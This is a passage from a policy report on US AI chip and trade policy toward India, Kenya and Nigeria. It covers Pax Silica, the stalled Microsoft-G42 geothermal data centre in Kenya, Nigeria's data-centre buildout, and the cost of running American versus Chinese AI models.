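The United States made its most valuable concession to India in May 2025, when BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule for all countries. The rule would have limited India to about 50,000 H100s by 2027, apart from the separate allowances for approved companies. Yotta's project alone would have almost twice that many chips. In November 2026, BIS also left India off its list of countries with a high risk of diversion. Developers now have a good reason to choose Mumbai over Johor, though the Commerce Secretary could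 add India to the list later.

India's trade talks with the United States also cover chips. In The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), published on 6 February, the two governments set out these terms for an interim agreement:

- They will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other data-centre equipment.
- India intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years.
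- India will end import-licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American computing and communications equipment.
- The United States will charge an 18 percent tariff on many Indian goods.
- Both will cooperate on export controls and remove barriers to digital trade.

The statement does not specify a number of chips or guarantee that they will remain free of licence requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis thought the framework had few specifics, and noted in *US India trade deal cuts tariffs eases tensions* (2026) that American customs officers were still applying the old 25 percent rate after the announcement.

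The White House nevertheless listed India among the countries with which Trump had "secured" trade agreements, IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) reported on 3 November. Two weeks later, India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the talks were nearly finished but India could sign only once Washington had its new tariff system in place (webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026)). India was still pursuing the agreement on 27 November.

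At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, announced several measures to help countries adopt AI. The American AI Exports Program would let partner countries' leading AI companies join its packages. A Tech Prosperity Corps would send technical volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps, and a new World Bank fund would help countries that struggle to adopt AI. He also announced work on standards for AI agents. None of these measures was only for India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

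Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" and advised countries not to aim for self-sufficiency. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) argued that Washington was offering sovereignty on its own terms while many partners were trying to depend less on the United States. Four months later, Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Indian customers lost access along with everyone else, which showed that a country can use the best technology without having any say over whether it stays available.

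### What Pax Silica commits India to

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. India joined on 20 February 2026, at the summit. By June the group had 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

Members sign the short *Pax Silica Declaration*, which covers areas from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. In the passage most useful to India, members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which commits them only to try. The declaration sets no budget, deadlines or chip quotas, and does not require members to ban any supplier. Members also support cooperation in protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". India gives up little by agreeing to this because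 it already restricts Chinese telecoms equipment.

At the signing in Delhi, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said "no to weaponised dependency". Helberg was probably referring to China, whose hold on critical minerals worries many members. But the declaration favours reducing "excessive dependencies" in general, and an Indian minister could reasonably include India's reliance on Nvidia's chips.

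On 15 November, India, the United States and eight other members also signed the San Francisco Declaration. It describes the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including software, ports and power grids, and proposes five working groups. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the declaration gives India no investment, contracts or automatic access to controlled technology.

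The trade scheme that the State Department launched in August is more practical. The department plans to give about $50 million to between one and three American organisations to build a system for tracking AI-related shipments. (Bean gives the sum as $50 billion, which appears to be a slip.) As U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* describes it, the system would work as follows:

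1. The shipper submits customs records and, if it wishes, commercial documents such as invoices.
2. AI software looks for anomalies and compares X-ray images and photographs of the cargo with the declared contents.
3. A tamper-resistant log follows the cargo from the freight facility to the destination port.
4. Customs officers in participating countries let approved shipments through a "Fast Lane".

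Panama will test the system first. India is one of 21 priority countries and economies. Several of them, such as Indonesia, had not joined Pax Silica. The department wants most of the work finished within two years, so Indian importers may not benefit before 2028.

A fast lane would shorten the wait at the port but not for an export licence. That suits India better than Malaysia, because Indian buyers do not currently need the licence. The log could also help against diversion by showing that a shipment had gone missing in transit, which a location check on an installed chip cannot do. But it would end at the port, so it would not show that an importer in Mumbai had later resold the servers.

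### Where Indian and American interests diverge

India wants some data to stay in the country. Its central bank has required companies to store Indian payment data locally since 2018, and a 2023 data-protection law lets the government restrict transfers abroad. American trade negotiators have long seen such rules as barriers to digital trade, which the February framework promises to address. But the White House told its audience in Delhi that countries using American AI could "keep sensitive data within their borders". Google, Microsoft and Amazon can satisfy both governments by building data centres in India. A small American software company may not be able to afford one, so it would gain most from looser rules.

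India also wants to make chips. Bhandari argues the government's AI policy papers treat computing power as something to buy rather than build, and contrasts this with its separate semiconductor programme. Micron's plant in Gujarat and Tata's in Assam are close to commercial production, and Tata has signed an agreement with ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, for a large factory in Dholera. India has 12 semiconductor projects worth about $18 billion, according to Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026).

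The comparison is a little unfair to the AI programme, because assembling and packaging chips is much easier than making a competitor to Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* describes a plan for an Indian GPU, but the chip would also have to be manufactured, and Digital India acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". If an Indian company had its chip made in Taiwan, it would still depend on a foreign factory, and American export rules might apply because of the tools used to make the chip.

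The US government is less interested in this plan than in selling India more American GPUs. The import licensing that India has agreed to end is one tool governments can use to encourage companies to make computers locally.

The Indian government's pool of AI chips includes products from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. All five companies are American, so an order from Washington could affect them all. Indian companies had already seen in the Nayara case how abruptly an American supplier can leave. India has more protection at the model layer, where a ministry can switch to Sarvam, Mistral or a local copy of DeepSeek.

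### Does Washington lack a strategy for India?

Lu and Winter-Levy's complaint that Washington overlooks large developing countries does not fit India very well. Since their article appeared in July 2025, India has hosted a senior American delegation, joined Pax Silica and agreed to a trade framework that mentions GPUs by name. Washington has done less well at turning this attention into commitments.

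| Result | Who was mainly responsible | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $67.5 billion in plans by Google, Microsoft and Amazon | The companies | Announced, with spending spread over several years |
| At least 38,231 GPUs at subsidised prices | The Indian government and private suppliers | Available to approved users |
| Indian foundation models | Indian developers with government support | Four developers launched models in February |
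| No national limit on chip imports | The US government | In effect, but Washington could change it |
| Pax Silica membership | Both governments | Signed, without binding obligations |
| Interim trade agreement | Both governments | Unsigned |

The timing suggests that American diplomacy did little to attract the largest investments. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their plans in late 2025, when American tariffs on many Indian goods stood at 50 percent and India had not yet joined Pax Silica. India's customers, engineers and room to build probably attracted the companies. Government decisions still helped. The companies could plan large sites more easily without the Diffusion Rule's limits, and India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services sold abroad from Indian data centres.

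India's clearest unmet request is for Washington to keep lowering tariffs. The joint statement says only that American negotiators intend to take this into consideration. Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reports that Washington has since assured India of lower tariffs than its competitors face, but that India is waiting to see the new tariff system before it signs the deal.

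India also lacks any lasting assurance of access to American technology. The United States has committed to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028, but has given India only a general promise of more trade. Indian buyers currently need no licence, so the difference would matter only if BIS changed its rules again. Washington could promise to consult India before restricting chips or models, and to keep updates available for equipment that Indian companies have already bought.

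A firm promise on chips would leave Washington with one less way to pressure India in the next dispute, so American officials have a reason to hold back. Until February 2026, the United States was charging India an additional tariff for buying Russian oil.

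## Kenya and Nigeria: data centres, finance and Chinese open models

Companies in Kenya and Nigeria, like those in India, can buy American AI chips without the licence that Malaysian companies now need. They have more trouble finding reliable electricity and enough paying customers to fill a large data centre than they do buying chips. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya in 2024, but it stalled after the government declined to commit to buying enough of its capacity. In Nigeria, African companies are building many of the new sites, and the authorities are creating customers for them by requiring some data to stay in the country. Developers in both countries can also download Chinese models for free, though there is little evidence on how many do.

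### Kenya's geothermal data centre

In March 2024 G42 and a local developer, EcoCloud, announced a 100-megawatt data centre, expandable to 1 gigawatt, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft joined in May, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. G42 would lead construction, and Microsoft would use the site for a new East African region of Azure, its cloud service. The site is at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi, where underground steam drives power stations. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI opportunity and climate solutions in Africa* (2024) describes a campus designed to run entirely on this geothermal energy.

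The partners also promised local-language AI models, an innovation lab with skills training, better internet connections and help with the government's cloud services. They planned to open the data centre within 24 months of signing the definitive agreements, World-Energy reports.

East Africa's data centres had a total live load of only 30 megawatts in 2025, according to an industry report cited in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Microsoft and G42 proposed to add more than three times as much at one site in the first phase alone. They probably did not intend to fill the site with AI chips straight away, since $1 billion would pay for only 33 megawatts of AI capacity at Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 million per megawatt.

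### The guarantee that Kenya would not give

Microsoft and G42 asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Under such a guarantee, the buyer pays for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use all of it. The government would not commit to as much as Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down.

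Sandy Okoth, who handles investment deals at the agency Invest Kenya, gave a similar account in public. He said G42 wanted state-backed assurances for the full expansion to 1 gigawatt, and that these would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment".

The size of the guarantee is not public, but a rough calculation shows why the government hesitated. Repaying $1 billion over ten years at 8 percent interest costs about $149 million a year, before electricity and staff. If the government had guaranteed half of that and its ministries had used only a fifth of the capacity they were paying for, it would have spent about $60 million a year on unused capacity.

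The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* points out that large cloud companies don't usually ask governments for purchase commitments. It suggests that Kenya had too few business customers to support a $1 billion site, and that lenders increasingly want guaranteed revenue in riskier countries. This is mostly the outlet's analysis, but the region's 30-megawatt load supports it. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa, where it already has data centres and private demand is greater.

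Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Kenya's technology ministry sent the National Treasury a concept note in 2025 to unlock funding for the project, but the Treasury did not approve it. By August 2025, officials and Microsoft executives knew that the data centre would miss its May 2026 target.

### How much power the site needed

In spring 2026, Ruto blamed electricity, saying Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to switch on one data centre because it needed 1,000 megawatts. Analysts disputed this in The Standard's *Ruto's claim on data centre power consumption untrue*. The 1,000 megawatts was the long-term goal, and the first phase needed a tenth of that.

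| | First phase, 100 MW | Full campus, 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Share of installed capacity (about 3,000 MW) | 3% | 33% |
| Share of record peak demand (2,444 MW) | 4% | 41% |

Kenya's generating capacity exceeded demand by more than 500 megawatts, based on figures in Tom's Hardware, but not every power station can run at full output in the evening, when demand is highest. Ruto said Kenya had resorted to daily power cuts between 5 pm and 10 pm, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would have made those cuts worse unless the state power company, KenGen, added new geothermal plants for it.

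Electricity was therefore a real obstacle to the full campus, but it poorly explains why the first phase did not start. The dispute over the guarantee explains that better. Ruto also had a political reason to emphasise power, since he was defending an unpopular plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other projects, partly by selling state assets. No official quoted in these accounts blamed a shortage of chips or an American export licence.

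### Where the project stands

Kenyan officials insist that the project is alive. Tolomia (2026), in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*, reports that John Tanui, the principal secretary at the information ministry, said talks were continuing and that the size of the data centre "still requires some structuring". A smaller, 60-megawatt site with EcoCloud was also under discussion. However, Global Finance's *Kenya's Power Grid Limits Tech Growth* calls the project abandoned.

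Microsoft's data centre project in Kenya is better described as stalled, though more recent signs have been poor. In September 2026 Microsoft put a government relations specialist in charge of East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called the data centre the company's "most stalled African project". A month later Microsoft told employees in Nairobi that it was closing its engineering operations there, according to *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026).

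Oracle, another American company, may reach Kenya first by starting smaller. It plans to open a Nairobi cloud region inside a data centre owned by a local company, iXAfrica. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reports that Tanui and an Oracle executive met on 13 November to discuss the launch. Because it is renting space, Oracle does not need customers for 100 megawatts on the day it opens. The telecoms company Airtel Africa is also building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, which it hoped to finish in 2026.

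### Nigeria's market and the missing American clouds

Nigeria has far more people than Kenya and over 19,000 technology start-ups, but in July 2025 Lu and Winter-Levy noted that no American hyperscaler had built a full-scale data centre there. Amazon had opened a small site in Lagos in 2023. Most Nigerian start-ups still run their AI work in Amazon, Microsoft or Google data centres abroad, according to Techpoint Africa. They pay in dollars, so their costs rise whenever the naira falls.

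Estimates of Nigeria's current data centre capacity differ widely. One Techpoint Africa article gives both 86 megawatts and "30+ MW", perhaps because one figure covers the whole building and the other only the computers. Intelpoint's *Rack Centre leads Nigeria's data centre in live capacity* counted 32.3 megawatts at the three largest operators in February 2026, and many of the other sites are below 2 megawatts.

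Forecasts differ even more. In January 2026 Techeconomy expected 330 to 340 megawatts by the end of the year, while Nairametrics (2025) reported a forecast of 218 megawatts by 2030. The lower forecast is more believable because the 14 data centres that Nigeria completed between 2020 and 2024 had a median size of 1.5 megawatts.

| Project in Lagos | Planned size | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
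| Kasi Cloud | 100 MW, starting with 5.5 MW | Launch ceremony in May 2026, with testing still to come |
| 21st Century Technologies | 50 MW | In development in January 2026 |
| Airtel's Nxtra | 38 MW | Opening date given as early 2026 or 2028 |
| Open Access Data Centres | 24 MW | Under construction in November 2025 |
| MTN | 9 MW | First phase opened in 2025; chips for AI planned for late 2026 |

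If the companies finished all five, they would have 221 megawatts, slightly more than G42's two completed buildings in Abu Dhabi. Much of this capacity is still only planned. Nigeria's sovereign wealth fund backs Kasi Cloud, and the governor of Lagos attended its launch, but only the company's first 5.5 megawatts were close to opening. That is enough for fewer than 3,000 advanced AI chips, at about 2 kilowatts each.

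African companies lead much of this construction. Kasi Cloud and 21st Century Technologies are Nigerian, and MTN is South African. Cassava, which will also operate the new Nvidia data centre in Egypt, plans to bring Nvidia chips to Nigeria, after South Africa, and rent them to local developers. American companies have less visible roles. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Equinix runs data centres in Lagos where Nigerian companies can rent space and connect directly to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

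Huawei's role is harder to measure. Arizton's *Nigeria Existing & Upcoming Data Center Portfolio* lists it with Tetracore Energy, a Nigerian energy company, among the country's data-centre investors and operators. The list includes more than a dozen other companies and gives no capacity for Huawei, so it is weak evidence that Huawei dominates this part of the market. Huawei could still supply equipment to other operators' data centres, which the list would not show.

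### How Nigeria is creating demand

Kenya declined to guarantee one company's revenue, whereas Nigeria is trying to attract investors by regulating where many organisations keep their data. From January 2027, Nigeria's central bank will require companies to hold payment data in the country, according to Oeil d'Afrique's *Centres de données au Nigeria* (2026). Infragora plans data centres in Lagos and Asaba to serve this market, but they will not open before 2028, so banks will first have to use existing operators.

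Nigeria's government also wants to pool its ministries' cloud spending. allAfrica's *FG Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy, Targets $750m Investment in 24 Months* (2026) reports that the government hopes to attract $250 million of private investment in the first year and $750 million within two years. In allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026), Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, the head of Nigeria's IT agency, said the aim is to turn data-sovereignty requirements into opportunities for investors.

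Kasi Cloud says that Nigerian companies spend an estimated $850 million a year on foreign cloud services. It wants that business, so it has a reason to choose a high figure. allAfrica's *Nigeria's Data Centre Market to Exceed $1bn* (2026) puts the domestic data-centre market at $288 million in 2025. If both figures are roughly right, Nigerian customers could fill many more local data centres than they do now.

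This approach spreads the risk more widely than Kenya's guarantee would have, but if local hosting costs more than a foreign cloud, banks will pass some of the difference on to their customers. The rules also support local storage more than local AI, because a bank can keep its payment records on ordinary servers in Lagos and still use a language model abroad for work that doesn't involve those records.

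Hosting data in an Equinix data centre in Lagos does not remove foreign control, because Equinix is American. A bank that rents space there and owns its servers is safer than one that also rents the servers, but it still depends on Equinix for power and access.

### What power and connections cost

Nigeria's power stations could in theory produce 13,000 megawatts, but the grid usually delivers only 5,000 to 6,000. Data centres therefore generate much of their own electricity, which costs 28 to 33 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Techpoint Africa. Supplying 5.5 megawatts all year would cost about $14.5 million at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $4.8 million at 10 cents. Kasi Cloud plans to combine a direct connection to the high-voltage grid with gas, solar panels and batteries.

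Expensive power accounts for little of the high price of renting AI chips in Africa. In May 2026 an Nvidia H100 cost about $13.55 an hour there, against a world average of $7.32. Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks these prices, blamed limited supply and high energy costs. But power for a chip that uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, would cost at most 66 cents an hour if self-generated in Nigeria, compared with 20 cents at a rate of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That difference of at most 46 cents is less than a tenth of the $6.23 gap in rental prices, so most of the gap must come from scarce chips, costly loans, low use or higher profits.

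Start-ups also pay for connections. Those that use a foreign cloud pay the provider to move data out, and those that host their own servers in Lagos pay for an internet connection and for private links to the large clouds. Techpoint Africa calls these links a significant expense but doesn't give their price. It says data takes 70 to 90 milliseconds to travel to a foreign data centre and back, compared with less than 5 for a local one. That delay can matter for detecting fraud during a payment, but a citizen waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice it.

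Undersea cables have made Lagos much better connected than the rest of Nigeria. Project BRIDGE, a national programme, aims to extend the country's fibre network from 35,000 to 125,000 kilometres. The World Bank is backing it with $500 million and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development with $100 million, according to Techpoint Africa. The extra fibre could do more than another data centre in Lagos to make an online health service usable at a clinic in northern Nigeria.

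### How far Chinese models have spread

DeepSeek's app had more than 125 million downloads worldwide by July 2025, according to Lu and Winter-Levy. This total does not show how many of the downloads were in Africa, although it is often taken as a sign that Chinese AI is winning in developing countries. It also excludes companies that run DeepSeek's open weights on their own or rented chips, and those companies matter more for long-term dependence than app downloads do.

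| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of DeepSeek's app, July 2025 | More than 125 million worldwide | Deleted apps; use of the open weights |
| Languages claimed by developers, July 2025 | 119 for Alibaba's Qwen3, 12 for Meta's Llama 4 | How well each model handles each language |
| Where Nigerian start-ups run AI, early 2026 | Mostly on American clouds | Which models they run there |
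| African businesses that say they have the affordable AI they need, August 2026 | 5% | Whose products they use or want |

The last figure comes from Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). It suggests that most African businesses have not settled on an AI supplier, so a large market is still open to both American and Chinese companies.

Download counts for open weights would not settle the question either, because one download can serve a million users and a student might download a model ten times without building anything. The most useful evidence would be a survey of African developers covering which model their product runs on, who hosts it and how hard it would be to replace.

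American companies can profit even when an African developer chooses a Chinese model. If a Lagos start-up runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, Amazon and Nvidia both get paid, while Alibaba, which develops Qwen, gets nothing directly. The United States would have lost the model layer but kept the chips and the cloud, and with them the power to cut off the start-up's account.

Language coverage is a weaker advantage for Chinese models than it appears from the number of languages they support. Lu and Winter-Levy give three Asian languages, Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, as examples of less common languages that Qwen3 supports. A Nigerian ministry can learn little from a long list of languages about whether the model can explain a vaccination schedule in Hausa. The ministry could find out by having Hausa-speaking nurses write 200 questions and grade several models' answers without knowing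 which model wrote them.

Freedom to modify a model may matter more. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight and have licences that allow changes, while most of the strongest American models are closed. *An Open Door*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains why this appeals to countries with little money. A large model is expensive to build but relatively cheap to fine-tune, so a university in Nairobi could train an existing model on Swahili medical texts. Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss also allow this. The university would need to test whichever model it chose for the security weaknesses that researchers have found in some versions of DeepSeek.

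### What a million questions a month would cost

Suppose a health ministry's chatbot answers a million questions a month, or about one every 2.6 seconds. If each question uses 1,000 tokens, including the chatbot's standing instructions and its answer, the chatbot uses a billion tokens a month.

The ministry could pay a foreign developer for each token, or run an open model on rented chips. The example assumes that a medium-sized model fits on one H100, and that the ministry rents a second for busy periods and breakdowns. The H100 prices are the averages for May 2026. The token prices are illustrative. The American service charges $2 per million tokens and the Chinese one charges 30 percent less, in line with the discounts that Chinese cloud companies offer in Southeast Asia.

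| Option | Price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| American service | $2 per million tokens | $2,000 |
| Chinese service | $1.40 per million tokens | $1,400 |
| Open model on two H100s at the world average price | $7.32 per chip per hour | $10,700 |
| Open model on two H100s rented in Africa | $13.55 per chip per hour | $19,800 |

The free model is by far the most expensive to run, because the ministry pays for two powerful chips around the clock even though they are idle much of the time. An American or Chinese developer spreads the cost of its chips over thousands of customers, and would have to charge nearly $20 per million tokens before the African H100s became cheaper. The comparison would also change if the chatbot became much busier, although the ministry might then need more chips.

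A smaller model could close most of the cost gap. In August 2025 Udutech began renting out processors in Lagos from less than $1 an hour. At that price, two would cost under $1,460 a month, about the same as the Chinese service. The processors are probably much weaker than H100s, so the ministry would have to check that a model small enough to run on them still gave safe answers. CSIS cites an estimate that small language models use less than 20 percent of the energy of large ones.

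The ministry could also pay an independent company by the token to run Qwen or DeepSeek, and citizens' questions would not go to China. The price could be close to that of the developers' own services because the company shares its chips among many customers. If the company shut down, the ministry could use the same model elsewhere.

At this volume, the Chinese service is only $600 a month cheaper than the American one, much less than the ministry would spend on staff to test the answers, translate them and deal with complaints. A price difference of 30 percent would matter far more to a start-up with a hundred million questions a month.

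### What African governments and researchers want

Ruto wants to raise Kenya's generating capacity to 10,000 megawatts by 2030. Okoth says the government has also pushed for lower off-peak electricity prices and for rules that would let data centres buy power directly from private producers over the state's lines. These measures would help factories as much as data centres, so they are easier to defend to voters than a guarantee for Microsoft.

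Some engineers think African countries should stop trying to copy the largest American sites. Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise recommends small, modular data centres beside geothermal or solar plants, which would not have to wait ten years for a better grid. Snehar Shah, the chief executive of iXAfrica, wants Africa to use its renewable energy to build more self-reliant systems. Shah has a commercial interest because his company sells data-centre space, but Oracle's choice of its building suggests that the idea can attract an American cloud provider.

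In October 2026 Nigeria proposed that African countries pool their computers for AI projects too large for any one of them (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). Sharing makes sense because researchers need large amounts of computing power only occasionally. But the pool might conflict with national rules on data. For example, a hospital in Lagos may not be allowed to send patient records to an idle computer in Nairobi.

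The African Union's AI strategy also calls for more regional cooperation. A proposed Africa AI Fund would invest $60 billion across the continent, aiming to create 500,000 jobs a year. That is only twice the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase. CSIS points out that governments would have to weigh such spending against debt repayments and public services, and that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access.

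A package built around American chips would meet few of these needs on its own. It would help Cassava or Kasi Cloud buy equipment, and more supply should bring down the $13.55 rental price. But chips would not have supplied Olkaria with electricity or customers, and an operator in Lagos would still have to buy its own generators.

The American AI Exports Program can be more useful than that, because companies may now offer only the layers a customer needs. One group could sell a Kenyan ministry a tested open-weight model that speaks Swahili, a year of technical help and space in iXAfrica's data centre. A federal lender could share the risk of unsold capacity, so that Kenya's Treasury would not bear all of it. The White House supported the Kenyan project in 2024, but two years later no one was willing to take that risk.
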